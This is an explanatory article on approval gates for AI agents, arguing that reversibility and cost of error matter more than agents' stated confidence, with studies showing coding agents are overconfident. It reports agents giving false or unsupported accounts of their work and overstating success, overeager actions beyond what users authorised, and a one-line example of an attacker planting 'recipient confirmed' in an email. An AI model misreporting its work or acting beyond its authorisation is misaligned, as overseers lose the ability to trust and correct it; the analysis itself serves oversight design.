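# Why model confidence is a poor basis for deciding which agent actions need review

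## When should a person review what an AI agent does?

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools such as a command shell, a web browser or a payment service. Definitions vary, but the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists the usual features as some independent planning, decision-making and action over multiple steps towards a user's goal. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* gives the example of an employee who asks Claude, the company's model, to submit the receipts from a business trip. The agent transcribes each photo, extracts the amount and the vendor, categorises the expense and files it in the employer's system. If the system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap, the agent may pause to ask whether it should look up the expense policy before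 trying again. An agent's trajectory is the full sequence of its actions on one task, together with the results it received.

An agent can cause harm when it files a claim, pays an invoice or deletes a folder, though not when it reads a receipt. Developers therefore build approval gates, where an action waits until a person, a rule or another model allows it. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) places the gate at the "commit point", after the agent has proposed an action and before the action affects the outside world. After that point, nobody can simply abort the action, and a mistake requires compensation, such as a refund or a restored backup. Some systems pause before every potentially consequential action, according to the review *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026). Others let the agent act and show a person the results afterwards, or let it run until a trigger such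 as sensitive data, an irreversible operation or low confidence stops it.

People can rarely review everything an agent does. IMDA calls continuous human oversight of all agent workflows impractical at scale, and Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code, the company's coding agent, was working on its own for longer. In *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, Taneja and Weber (2026) had an agent install 53 software add-ons behind a gate made by Pheo, the company where they both work. The gate stopped the agent 170 times, about three times per add-on. Ordinary shell commands accounted for 145 of those stops, so an operator willing to let such commands run unattended would have faced 25.

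The other problem with constant prompting is approval fatigue, the decline in a reviewer's attention as requests accumulate. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) notes that users click approve by reflex when there are too many prompts, but the agent can do irreversible damage when there are too few. Someone therefore has to choose which actions need review. They can base that choice on how confident the agent is or on what the action would do if it were wrong.

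### Confidence, calibration and discrimination

Confidence is the probability a system assigns to its answer being right or its action succeeding. A coding agent may state it in words, for example by reporting an 80% chance that its patch will pass the tests, or a program may compute it from the model's outputs.

An agent is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it succeeds, so that it completes 80% of the tasks to which it gives 80% confidence. Miscalibration is usually measured by the expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate it, an evaluator groups the agent's forecasts into bands of confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and actual success rate in each band, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of forecasts in the band. An agent that reports 90% confidence on each of 100 tasks and completes 60 of them has an ECE of 0.30.

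Discrimination is how well confidence ranks successes above failures. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures this as the probability that a randomly chosen success received higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than random guessing, and 1 is perfect. An agent that gives 70% confidence to every task it later completes and 40% to every task it later fails has an AUROC of 1.

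An agent's confidence can be well calibrated and still not distinguish its successes from its failures. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that a constant forecast can be perfectly calibrated. Suppose an agent completes 70 of every 100 tasks and reports 70% confidence on all of them. Its ECE is zero, but its AUROC is 0.5, which is no better than chance. A manager with time to review 30 tasks can't use these forecasts to find the 30 failures, and picking 30 tasks at random would catch about nine. A rule that sends every task below 80% confidence to review would send all 100, while a 60% cut-off would send none.

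Overconfidence is easier to correct, at least in theory, when an agent's confidence is still consistently lower on the tasks it fails. For example, an agent that reports 99% on tasks it completes and 98% on tasks it fails is badly overconfident, but a cut-off between those figures would separate the two groups perfectly. Choosing the cut-off requires a record of past failures, and there is almost no such record for the most serious actions.

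An agent's confidence can also refer to either a single step or a whole trajectory, and multiplying the step figures gives the trajectory figure only if the steps succeed or fail independently. Lin and colleagues show this with a two-step task in which one toss of a fair coin settles both steps. If both steps succeed on heads, the task has a 50% chance of success. If one succeeds on heads and the other on tails, the task can never succeed. Each step has a 50% chance in both cases, so multiplying gives 25% either way. Confidence in the whole task is also an unsafe guide to a single step. A well-calibrated forecast that a task will probably succeed is not a forecast about the payment in its twelfth step, and the review decision concerns that payment.

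### Reversibility, blast radius and external commitment

Reversibility is whether anyone can restore the state before an action, who can do it, and how hard it is. A user can restore a file from the recycle bin in seconds, but a wiped database with no backup is gone for good. Blast radius is how many systems, records or people a wrong action could affect. For example, a faulty address edit meant for one customer changes every customer's record if its filter is missing. An external commitment is an effect on an outside party that the agent's side cannot withdraw alone, such as a payment that a supplier would have to agree to return.

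An action can have one of these properties without the others. An email to one client has limited reach but is still an external commitment. A bad configuration change can take a service down for all its users, yet an engineer may be able to reverse it within a minute. *SoK* (2025), a survey of trust and authorisation in agent systems, scores a proposed action for the confidentiality of the data it touches, the difficulty of restoring the earlier state and the reach of its effects. It takes the highest of these scores as the risk, so low scores on two of them cannot offset a high score on the third.

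A consequence-based gate groups actions with similar possible effects into consequence tiers and gives every action in a tier the same level of review. In Anthropic's example, a user can let Claude read a calendar at any time but require approval before it sends anyone an invitation. IMDA's examples of critical steps that might need a person's approval are deleting a database and making a payment above a set amount.

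### The cost rule

Confidence and consequence meet in a short calculation, which DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, set out for language-model agents. Let p be the probability that the agent's action is right. Let c_l be the cost of a review, mostly the reviewer's time, and c_w the larger cost of a wrong action. A right action costs nothing. If the agent acts without review, the expected cost is (1 − p) × c_w. If the action goes to a reviewer who catches every error, the cost is c_l, whatever p may be. Acting without review is therefore cheaper when

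(1 − p) × c_w < c_l

which rearranges to

p > 1 − c_l / c_w

For an agent with calibrated confidence, no other threshold gives a lower expected cost. Suppose a review costs $2.

| Action | Cost of an error | Confidence needed to skip review | Expected cost of acting unreviewed at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal draft | $10 | 0.8 | $0.50 |
| Customer refund | $200 | 0.99 | $10 |
| Database deletion | $200,000 | 0.99999 | $10,000 |

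An agent that is 95% confident about each of the three actions should finish the draft without asking, since a $2 review would prevent an expected loss of only 50 cents. It should ask about the refund, where the same review would prevent an expected loss of $10. The deletion has an expected loss of $10,000, which justifies a much more expensive check, such as a second reviewer or a trial restore of the backup. A rule that required review only when confidence fell below 90% would let all three actions proceed without review.

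Errors in an agent's confidence also cost more when the stakes are higher. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that if an agent overstates its chances by a constant amount, its effective threshold drops by that amount. The models they tested overstated their accuracy more often than they understated it. An agent that is five points too confident will, at the margin, skip review on drafts that are only 75% likely to be right, which costs 50 cents more per draft than reviewing them. The same overconfidence costs $10 per case at the refund threshold and $10,000 at the deletion threshold.

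The rule is hard to apply because it treats c_w, the cost of a wrong action, as known and fixed, which DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju list as a limitation. Few organisations could put a dollar figure on a wrong email, and models that are told the costs do not reliably act on them. Reversibility, blast radius and external commitment help because they indicate whether c_w is large, and an engineer can often assess them before the action runs. They rank costs only roughly, but that is enough to separate a draft from a deletion when the true costs differ by a factor of 20,000.

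This reasoning predates language models. Chow's 1970 rejection rule, which Lin and colleagues restate for agents, lets a classifier decline to answer when its highest probability falls below a threshold. Declining carries a fixed penalty, which determines the threshold. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) considers errors with unequal consequences. It observes that a bank can rationally refuse a large card transaction that is most likely legitimate, because the loss from fraud grows with the amount.

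### How much evidence a high threshold takes

A threshold of 0.99999 means an error rate below 1 in 100,000, and someone has to establish that the agent meets it. If the agent's true error rate is e, the chance that it handles n independent cases without an error is (1 − e)^n. A tester who sees no errors can rule out, at the 95% level, any e for which that chance is below 5%. Solving (1 − e)^n = 0.05 for small e gives roughly e = 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Showing an error rate below 1 in 100,000 therefore takes about 300,000 error-free cases. The refund threshold takes about 300 and the draft threshold about 15.

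Checking those 300,000 cases at $2 each would cost $600,000. At any level of stakes, proving that an agent can safely skip review takes about 3 × c_w / c_l cases at c_l each, so it costs about 3 × c_w, as much as three of the errors that review is meant to prevent. For drafts that is $30, which the savings from skipping review soon cover. For deletions, time is a bigger obstacle than money, because a company that deletes ten databases a year would need 30,000 years to collect the cases.

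High stated confidence does not get around this arithmetic. An agent may well report 99.999% confidence on some deletions and 95% on others, and the first group may really be safer. But to confirm that the 99.999% figure is calibrated, a tester would still need about 300,000 error-free cases from that group alone. Reducing c_w usually takes less work. If an engineer has just tested a backup, a wrong deletion might cost $200 of work instead of $200,000, and the threshold falls from 0.99999 to 0.99.

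In practice, the decision to let an agent act alone often rests on much less evidence. Taneja and Weber examined the habit of doing so after ten clean approvals. Ten successes in a row are consistent, at the 95% level, with a true failure rate as high as 25.9%. That is an upper bound, and on a neutral prior the chance that the eleventh action fails is about 8%. They also point out that the record includes only actions a person approved, a problem that more data of the same kind would not fix. If the reviewer was rejecting the bad ones, a clean run is evidence about the reviewer, but the operator needs to know how often the agent will fail without one.

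Other formulations of the problem give numbers of similar size. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) describes a regulator who considers an unsafe deployment a hundred times worse than an unnecessary delay and who starts from even odds. The regulator needs at least 915 clean tests if the harm occurs once in 100 cases, and at least 92,097 if it occurs once in 10,000.

A low failure rate per action can also add up to a high risk over a long run. Taneja and Weber calculate that with a failure rate of 0.5%, 1,000 unattended actions carry a 99.3% chance of at least one failure. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) show that the number of attempts a clean test record covers depends on what happens after a failed attempt. They consider a dangerous task with four stages and an agent that failed all ten tests at each stage. If a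 failure sends the agent back to the start, the record supports a claim, at 97.5% confidence, that the risk of completing the task stays within 1% over 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress, the record supports that claim for only 10 attempts. Both figures assume that no stage is easier in deployment than in the test, which the test does not check.

### Reviewers who miss errors

The cost rule above assumed a reviewer who catches everything. Suppose instead that the reviewer catches a share r of errors. The rest, 1 − r, is the gate's miss rate: the share of dangerous actions it lets through. Sending an action to review now costs c_l plus the expected loss from errors that slip past, (1 − p) × (1 − r) × c_w. Review pays only when that total is below (1 − p) × c_w, which simplifies to

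1 − p > c_l / (r × c_w)

When r is 1, this is the earlier rule. If a reviewer catches half the errors in refunds, a $2 review is worthwhile only when the chance of an error exceeds 2%, up from 1%. If a reviewer catches one in five errors in drafts, review is never worth the money, because the required error probability reaches 100%. For deletions, the confidence below which review is worthwhile barely changes, from 0.99999 to 0.99998. Reviewing a deletion is well worth $2 when the agent is 95% confident, but if the reviewer misses half the errors, those that get through still carry an expected loss of $5,000 per reviewed deletion, so the review is far from sufficient.

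The formula leaves out two things. The first is the false-block rate, the share of harmless actions that reviewers stop. Those stops cause delay and rework. The second is harder to handle: r depends on how many actions the gate sends to review. Approval fatigue lowers r, so sending every draft to review weakens the check on the rare deletion.

The calculation changes again if the reviewer takes over the task instead of only approving or refusing the action, because the reviewer can then introduce new mistakes. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) models a junior agent that can hand its work to a senior agent that is right with probability q. Leaving aside the cost of the junior's remaining steps, the junior should hand over when its own chance of success is below q minus the ratio of the escalation cost to the cost of an error. If escalation costs $2, an error costs $200, and the senior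 is right 97% of the time, the threshold is 0.96, so a junior with a 95% chance of success should hand over. If the senior is right 90% of the time, the threshold drops to 0.89 and the same junior should carry on.

### Success, authorisation and severity

All of these formulas treat p as the probability that an action is "right", which can mean that it will succeed, that it is authorised, or that it would do little harm if it went wrong. Suppose an agent told to free up disk space proposes to delete a team's old backups. It may be 99% confident that the deletion will free the space, and be correct, but that confidence doesn't cover whether the user meant to let it touch backups or how much harm would follow if someone needed one next week. Engineers call an action overeager if it serves the user's goal but goes beyond what the user authorised. Confidence that an action will succeed doesn't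 guard against this, because an overeager action can succeed and still be unauthorised.

Whether an action is authorised depends on facts outside the task. Taneja and Weber describe an add-on whose instructions fetch a vendor's install script from the internet and run it immediately. The vendor is real, the script is what it appears to be, and the security scanners rate the add-on clean, but many operators would still forbid an agent to run it unattended. An action acceptable at a two-person startup may be forbidden at a bank. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) makes this a formal condition. A risky tool can stay unavailable, even if it is relevant and useful for the task, until the system has established, for example, a confirmed recipient or the user's explicit approval. The confirmation must come from a trusted source, because otherwise an attacker could write "recipient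 confirmed" in an email that the agent reads.

Confidence is still useful in authorisation. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* separates whether an action follows the rules from whether it does what the user wanted. A program can check whether an action follows the rules by comparing a purchase with a budget or a file with a list of permitted folders. Whether it does what the user wanted can only be estimated, and the paper favours showing the user that estimate along with its confidence. The gate in *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) applies its checks in a fixed order. It denies forbidden actions however confident the system is about the user's intent, then asks for clarification if confidence is low, then requires confirmation for high-risk effects. Only actions with high confidence and low risk run immediately.

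Severity can differ between cases with the same chance of failure. Lin and colleagues compare two trajectories that are equally likely to fail. A threshold on risk treats them alike, even though a simple clarifying question would rescue one and the other has passed the point where intervention helps.

A designer could try to combine everything in one number by having the agent estimate the probability that a fully informed user would endorse the action. That would be a more useful p than the probability of passing a test, but it would still leave out c_w, and a low estimate would not show what the doubt was about. Doubt about the code is a reason to run a test, doubt about permission is a reason to ask the owner, and a large possible loss is a reason to make a backup.

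Engineers usually keep separate triggers for review. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has the agent escalate if its probability of success is below a threshold, the action is irreversible, or the cost exceeds its spending limit. High confidence therefore never exempts an irreversible or over-limit action from review. This is sound for the database deletion, because nobody could collect the evidence that would justify an exemption, but it is wasteful for small irreversible actions. The guide counts sending an email as irreversible, so an agent that is 95% confident in a routine message, where a mistake would cost $10, still has to wait for a $2 review that saves 50 cents on average.

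## Coding agents asked to predict their own success

The cost rule requires a usable estimate of p, the probability that an agent's work is right. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested whether coding agents can provide one. They drew 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark in which an agent repairs or extends real software and automated tests check whether its patch works. The tasks are hard. Solutions change an average of 107 lines across four files, and an attempt can take about 15 minutes. OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex solved 35% of the tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 solved 27% and Google's Gemini 3 Pro solved 22%.

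For each attempt, a separate agent running on the same model estimated the probability of success. Because the model was fixed, differences between estimates come from what the estimator could see and what its prompt asked for. Every estimator could read files, search the code and inspect the version history, but it had read-only access so that it could not see test results.

### What each estimator could see

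Kaddour and colleagues collected estimates under four conditions:

- **Before the work**, the estimator saw the task description and the untouched repository.
- **During the work**, it saw the coding agent's trajectory up to that point, at 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps.
- **After the work**, it saw the task description, the finished patch and the repository with the patch applied.
- **After the work, looking for bugs**, it saw the same material, but its prompt told it to search for flaws, edge cases and gaps before giving a number.

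The third condition is the closest to how a company would use confidence to decide which patches to review. An agent finishes a patch, a second agent rates it, and a person reviews only the patches with low ratings.

### Predicted and actual success

The table gives the average prediction in each condition, with the AUROC in brackets.

| Model | Actual success | Before the work | After the work | After, looking for bugs |
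|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% (0.62) | 73% (0.58) | 61% (0.55) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% (0.53) | 77% (0.51) | 62% (0.57) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% (0.64) | 61% (0.55) | 47% (0.64) |

All three models were overconfident in all three conditions, and their errors were mostly overestimates. Across models and methods, 62% of predictions on failing tasks put the chance of success at 0.7 or higher, while only 11% of predictions on successful tasks put it below 0.3.

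The agents' ratings were also poor at separating successes from failures, and Gemini's ratings of finished patches were barely better than chance. The 95% intervals for this measure are wide, running from 0.46 to 0.70 for GPT's ratings after the work and from 0.42 to 0.67 for Claude's. These data are compatible with a modestly useful ranking but not a very good one.

For all three models, estimates made before the work ranked outcomes slightly better than estimates made after it. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that seeing a plausible patch anchors the later estimate. In one task, which was to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser, the estimator initially gave a 45% chance of success because the fix depended on an exact internal name that it had no way to look up. After seeing a tidy patch, the estimator gave 82%, but the patch failed. None of the differences between early and late estimates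 is statistically significant on its own, and the three models were tested on the same 100 tasks, so their results are not independent.

A second opinion from another model would not have helped much. Before the work began, all three models made the same pass-or-fail prediction for 87% of tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

Favouritism towards a model's own work does not explain the overconfidence either. In a smaller check with 25 tasks, both models rated GPT's patches higher than Gemini's, GPT by 23 points and Gemini by 19. A related bias may worsen overconfidence in products where the coding agent reviews its work within the same session. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models rate identical patches in different positions in a conversation. AUROC was 0.99 when the patch arrived in a fresh conversation, 0.92 when it appeared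 as the model's own earlier turn, and 0.89 when the model wrote and rated it in one response. The ratings rose most for incorrect patches. The 0.99 is far above the other figures for coding agents in this section, so the drop in AUROC is more informative than the absolute values.

### Doubt during the work

Between the first and third checkpoints, the agents' average estimate of their own success fell from 67% to 47% for GPT, from 87% to 67% for Gemini and from 58% to 17% for Claude, which by then was underestimating its chances. A company might hope to stop a failing agent early by watching for such a fall.

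Falling confidence was almost useless as a warning, because it fell about as much on tasks that ended well. Average confidence on successes and failures never differed by more than five points. Claude's confidence fell slightly further on the tasks it completed (46 points) than on the tasks it failed (38 points). An alarm triggered by falling confidence would have been as likely to interrupt a good run as a bad one. Gemini is a partial exception, since its AUROC rose from 0.49 at the first checkpoint to 0.64 at the later two.

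### Telling the reviewer to look for bugs

The bug-finding prompt lowered the average predicted chance of success by 12 to 15 points and had the lowest calibration error of the individual methods. It cut the share of failing tasks rated 0.7 or higher from 72% to 45%.

Asking the reviewer to look for bugs can improve its estimate, as it did on a task for the Open Library website that required search results to include a new identifier. The patch added the identifier to a list of fields to fetch, but it failed. The ordinary reviewer had given it an 85% chance of success. The bug-finding reviewer followed the code further, found that a later function would drop the field from the output, and gave it 25%.

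Kaddour and colleagues then checked whether the prompt had helped the reviewer find real faults or had just lowered its ratings overall. GPT's ratings fell by 12 points on failing patches and 11 on working ones, so the ranking did not improve. Gemini's fell by 18 points on failing patches and 5 on working ones, and Claude's by 16 and 8. The larger drops on failing patches suggest that Gemini and Claude found real faults, although neither model's difference is statistically significant.

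### A gate that accepts every patch rated 0.7 or higher

Suppose a company merges any patch rated at least 0.7 and sends the rest to a person. The three models produced 300 patches, of which 84 worked and 216 failed. The ordinary reviewer rates 72% of the failing patches at 0.7 or higher, so this rule has a miss rate of 72% and merges about 156 failing patches.

Even on the generous assumption that the gate also accepts all 84 working patches, the company merges 240 patches without review, and 65% of them are broken. If the gate accepts working patches only as often as failing ones, which is close to what an AUROC near 0.5 implies, 72% of the merged patches are broken, the same share as if the company had picked patches at random.

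With the bug-finding reviewer, the gate accepts about 97 failing patches. Even if it also accepts all 84 working patches, 54% of the accepted patches fail. This reviewer costs $0.52 a patch instead of $0.23, which adds $87 for 300 patches, or about $1.50 for each additional failing patch it keeps out. The improvement is worth the money, but someone still needs to read the accepted patches before merging them.

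A stricter cut-off would not rescue the gate for every model. When Gemini's predictions were near 100%, only about 20% of the patches worked.

### What recalibration fixes

Platt scaling is a standard remedy for this kind of overconfidence. It fits an S-shaped curve to past scores with known outcomes, then uses the curve to convert each score into a probability. When Kaddour and colleagues applied it to GPT's ratings of finished patches, the ECE fell from 0.42 to 0.01, far below the 0.30 with the bug-finding prompt.

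The correction curve rises steadily, so it keeps the patches in the same order and the AUROC stays at 0.58. Because the original scores hardly separated working patches from failing ones, accurate probabilities must be fairly close to GPT's overall success rate of 35% for almost every patch. The gate at 0.7 would now accept almost nothing.

That is an improvement, because the company learns not to merge GPT's patches unread. But the company built the gate to save reviewers' time, and a reviewer who can open only some of the patches has no better idea of which to open first. As a rough illustration, assume that the scores of working and failing patches follow bell curves of equal width. To catch 90% of GPT's failures, a reviewer working up from the lowest score would have to open about 88 of every 100 patches. Opening 88 at random would catch 88% of the failures. More than half of the 12 unopened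 patches would be broken.

Some corrections improve calibration but make the ranking worse. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Comes from Experience*, warn about methods that pull every score towards the average success rate. In their tests of Gemini 3.5 Flash on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, one such method cut the calibration error (ECE) from 0.109 to 0.015, but the AUROC, which measures ranking, fell from 0.587 to 0.454, which is worse than chance. A vendor could therefore report a low calibration error for a score that is useless for choosing what to review.

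### Evidence from a larger set of tasks

The experiment by Kaddour and colleagues is small, and Gemini's AUROC rests on only 22 solved tasks. The experiment also covers only one kind of work, and newer models have since replaced the three it tested.

In the first of three experiments in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025), models from Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic predicted whether they could solve each of 1,140 short Python tasks before attempting them. The prompt included a warning that a wrong prediction of success could lead to a very serious mistake. Every model was overconfident, but most ranked the tasks better than chance. More capable models did not generally rank them better, although Claude models did improve with capability.

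The second experiment offered models a series of nine contracts, each paying $1 for correct code and charging $1 for incorrect code. Barkan and colleagues chose the tasks so that each model would succeed on half of them. All the models kept predicting success rates above 50%, even when they could see their earlier failures. Claude Sonnet 3.5 still learned to turn down about half the contracts and made a profit, while GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many as before and roughly broke even. The models' choices were broadly rational given their estimates, so the poor decisions came mainly from overestimating their chances of success.

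The third experiment is closest to the work of Kaddour and colleagues. Ten models worked through 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, an easier benchmark than SWE-bench Pro, and estimated their chances of success after every tool call. They were told in the prompt that accurate estimates mattered more than finishing the task. All ten were overconfident, and models with a reasoning budget did no better than the others.

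The Claude Sonnet models in Barkan and colleagues' experiment became more confident as they worked, whereas confidence fell in Kaddour and colleagues' later study. This may be because Barkan and colleagues questioned the agent doing the work, while Kaddour and colleagues had another agent read the working agent's trajectory. The Sonnet models' confidence rose quickly on tasks they would complete and slowly on tasks they would fail, so their ranking of the tasks improved at first and then got worse.

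Estimates made before the work aren't reliably better than later ones either. Four of the ten models ranked tasks significantly better after submitting their answers than at the first step. Overconfidence is the more consistent finding, while ranking quality varies with the model, the task and when the model is asked.

### Later models and other kinds of work

Most of the later tests also found overconfidence. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found it in GPT-5.1 agents on all five of its benchmarks, with an ECE between 0.24 and 0.66. Average task success across five models also fell slightly, from 28.6% to 27.0%, as the prompts required more elaborate reports of uncertainty.

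Stated confidence appears to rank patches better in some later work. Zhang and colleagues asked four models to state their confidence in patches for about 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. AUROC ranged from 0.70 for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 0.83 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, and ECE from 0.11 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 0.50 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The study differed from the SWE-bench Pro test in that the tasks were easier, each model wrote its patch in a single call, and the researchers had switched off extended reasoning. Even so, the results suggest that the near-chance rankings on SWE-bench Pro are not a fixed property of coding models.

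Gemini 3.5 Flash solved 58% of its tasks. With an AUROC of 0.83, and on the same bell-curve assumption as before, a reviewer would have to open about 66 of every 100 patches to catch 90% of its failures. The reviewer could skip the other 34, of which only about four would be broken. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm a broken patch could do.

Zhang and colleagues also found that stated confidence distinguishes success from failure best where failure is already visible. On two benchmarks where the transcript usually reveals the outcome, the average AUROC was 0.95. On AppWorld, where an agent operates everyday apps and a failed run can look successful, it was 0.72. In their example, an agent orders groceries and adds the delivery to a calendar. Every call to the software reports success and the agent states 90% confidence, but it has left out the delivery slot, so the date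 defaults to today.

In web research, agents' stated confidence separates success from failure well at the end of a task but poorly before then. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models on questions that take many searches to answer. Confidence at the final step had an average AUROC of 0.85. No signal tested exceeded 0.60 halfway through, and all were still below 0.70 at 90% of the way through. The agents often switched to a different line of search, so their early confidence referred to one they later dropped.

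For a research agent that only reads pages, waiting until the end does little harm, and Li and colleagues recommend using the final confidence to decide whether to start again. An agent that sends a payment halfway through its task needs a decision at that point, when its confidence is still a weak signal.

A newer and much stronger model shows the same overconfidence on harder problems. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open conjectures in geometry that it estimated it had at least an even chance of settling. On the 87 that remained after an audit, it predicted an average success rate of 61.7% and solved 10.3%. The AUROC was 0.714, based on only nine successes. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems it had rated 0.75 or higher and 5 of the other 70. The ratings were useful for allocating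 computing time, but a gate that approved attempts rated 0.75 or higher without review would have been wrong 13 times out of 17.

In everyday use, developers more often see an agent's written summary than a probability. A reviewer who opens a patch only when the summary sounds unsure is still relying on the agent's confidence. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He et al., 2026) checked 435 reports from real sessions against records of what the agents had done and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. In a separate collection of claims that agents had retracted after a user objected, 69% overstated the success of the task. *AgentSWE* (2026), which tests coding agents on building other agents, also found agents claiming to have finished work when their own records contradicted it.

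### Failed tests and actual harm

SWE-bench Pro counts a patch as a failure if it does not pass the tests, regardless of how much damage it could do. Most failing patches only require another attempt, because nobody has merged them yet. A patch that deletes a database column another team's reports depend on can still pass every test, and the benchmark would count it as a success.

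## Training agents to recognise when they will fail

The researchers who found coding agents overconfident used off-the-shelf models and changed only the prompts. Training might produce better forecasts. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, to estimate with every action, on a scale from 0 to 100, the chance that the whole attempt would succeed. The main test was ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores such as heating an object and putting it in the right place.

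There are usually many routes to the goal, so it is often unclear whether a single step was correct. Hathidara therefore trained the forecasts against the outcome of the whole attempt.

### How repeated attempts supply the labels

The method builds on group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning in which a model attempts the same task several times and training reinforces the attempts that did better than the group's average. Each training round used four tasks, with six attempts at each. An attempt ends in success (Y = 1) or failure (Y = 0), and that outcome becomes the label for every step in the attempt, so nobody has to grade individual steps.

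Each step then earns a reward for its stated confidence, c:

1 − (c − Y)²

This is the Brier reward, a strictly proper scoring rule, which means the expected reward is highest when the agent states the true probability. If an attempt has a 20% chance of success, an agent earns 0.84 on average by saying 20%, 0.35 by overstating its chances at 90%, and 0.80 by understating them at 0%.

The training signal for each step adds two differences:

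(Y − the group's success rate) + (the step's reward − the group's average reward)

The first difference trains the agent to do the task, and the second trains it to forecast. If two of six attempts succeed, every step in a successful attempt gets 0.67 from the first difference. The second adds or subtracts a little, depending on whether the step's forecast scored above or below the group's average.

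Hathidara tried four versions of the calibration reward, each with an extra term that discouraged confidence scores from bunching together or at the extremes. A control agent received only a small bonus for writing its confidence in the right format.

### Results on ALFWorld

| Measure | Untrained | Format bonus only | Four calibration rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that succeeded | 20.1% | 18.8% | 18.9–20.3% |
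| ECE, all steps | 0.419 | 0.429 | 0.053–0.115 |
| AUROC, first three steps | 0.689 | 0.708 | 0.737–0.790 |
| Success rate of the 10% most confident early steps | 49% | 47% | 56–66% |

The agent's forecasts improved, and it was still about as good at the chores. The control agent barely changed, so the improvement came from the calibration reward.

Hathidara attributes much of the improvement in ECE to the agent learning the base rate of success. Failed attempts run longer than successful ones, so only 5.7% of the untrained agent's steps belonged to attempts that succeeded, while its average confidence was 47.5%. Training lowered average confidence to between 8% and 16%. An agent that reported 5% confidence at every step would have an average squared error of about 0.05. The trained agents' errors were between 0.044 and 0.054, so over all steps they did about as well as a constant estimate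 of 5%.

Confidence in the first few steps is more useful, because it can save work. Out of 100 attempts, the agent completes about 20. If an operator continued only the 50 with the highest average confidence over the first three steps, the agent would still complete about 18, for roughly half the work. However, the untrained agent's confidence was already good enough for this, and training did not improve on it.

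### Which task will fail and which attempt will fail

An agent can rank steps well by identifying which tasks are hard or by detecting when an attempt is going wrong. Hathidara measured the two abilities separately. Ranking different tasks by the agent's early confidence gave an AUROC of 0.83 before training and 0.85 to 0.90 afterwards, though only one of the four gains was statistically significant.

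The clearer change was that the agent recognised hard tasks sooner. Training raised the AUROC at the first step from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70. In a check on 64 tasks with random sampling turned off, the untrained agent's first-step estimate was always exactly 50%.

Training did not detectably help the agent tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. The AUROC for this was 0.61 before training and 0.59 to 0.66 afterwards, and no version met the criterion Hathidara had set in advance. On TextWorld, a set of text adventure games, a paired comparison showed a gain of 0.07 over the first three steps. But the gain is hard to credit to the calibration reward, because the trained agent's AUROC there was only 0.51 and the control agent's was 0.52.

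An approval gate depends on the ability that did not improve. A company that lets an agent pay invoices has already decided that the task is suitable, and now needs to know which payment is wrong. Knowing that one supplier's invoices are difficult would help the company assign the work, but it would not identify the bad payment among them.

The evidence is also limited to small models and one training run per reward. A 14-billion-parameter version improved from 0.697 to 0.729, a gain within the margin of error.

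### Scoring a finished trajectory

Another approach leaves the agent unchanged and trains a separate program to predict success from the agent's trajectory, the record of its steps. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) describes one such method, Holistic Trajectory Calibration. It takes the probabilities that the agent's language model assigns to each word fragment it writes and condenses them into 48 features, such as how confidence changes between steps, how much it fluctuates within a step, and how high it is at the start and end. A logistic regression, which is simple enough to train on a few hundred trajectories, then turns these features into a probability of success.

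The table compares the agent's stated confidence with the better of the two versions of the method.

| Benchmark | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, new method | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (factual questions) | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.655 | 0.752 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.454 | 0.102 | 0.593 | 0.706 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions) | 0.656 | 0.031 | 0.614 | 0.644 |

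Calibration improved much more than ranking. On Humanity's Last Exam, the new probabilities were very accurate on average, but they separated right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than the agent's stated confidence had.

Calibration could also be poor on unfamiliar tasks. A calibrator trained on SimpleQA had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.304 on GPQA, and one trained on another set of exam questions had an ECE of 0.504 on Humanity's Last Exam. A calibrator trained on seven benchmarks together did better. On GAIA, a set of assistant tasks it had not been trained on, its ECE was 0.118, compared with 0.142 for a calibrator trained on GAIA itself, although its AUROC was lower (0.647 against 0.686).

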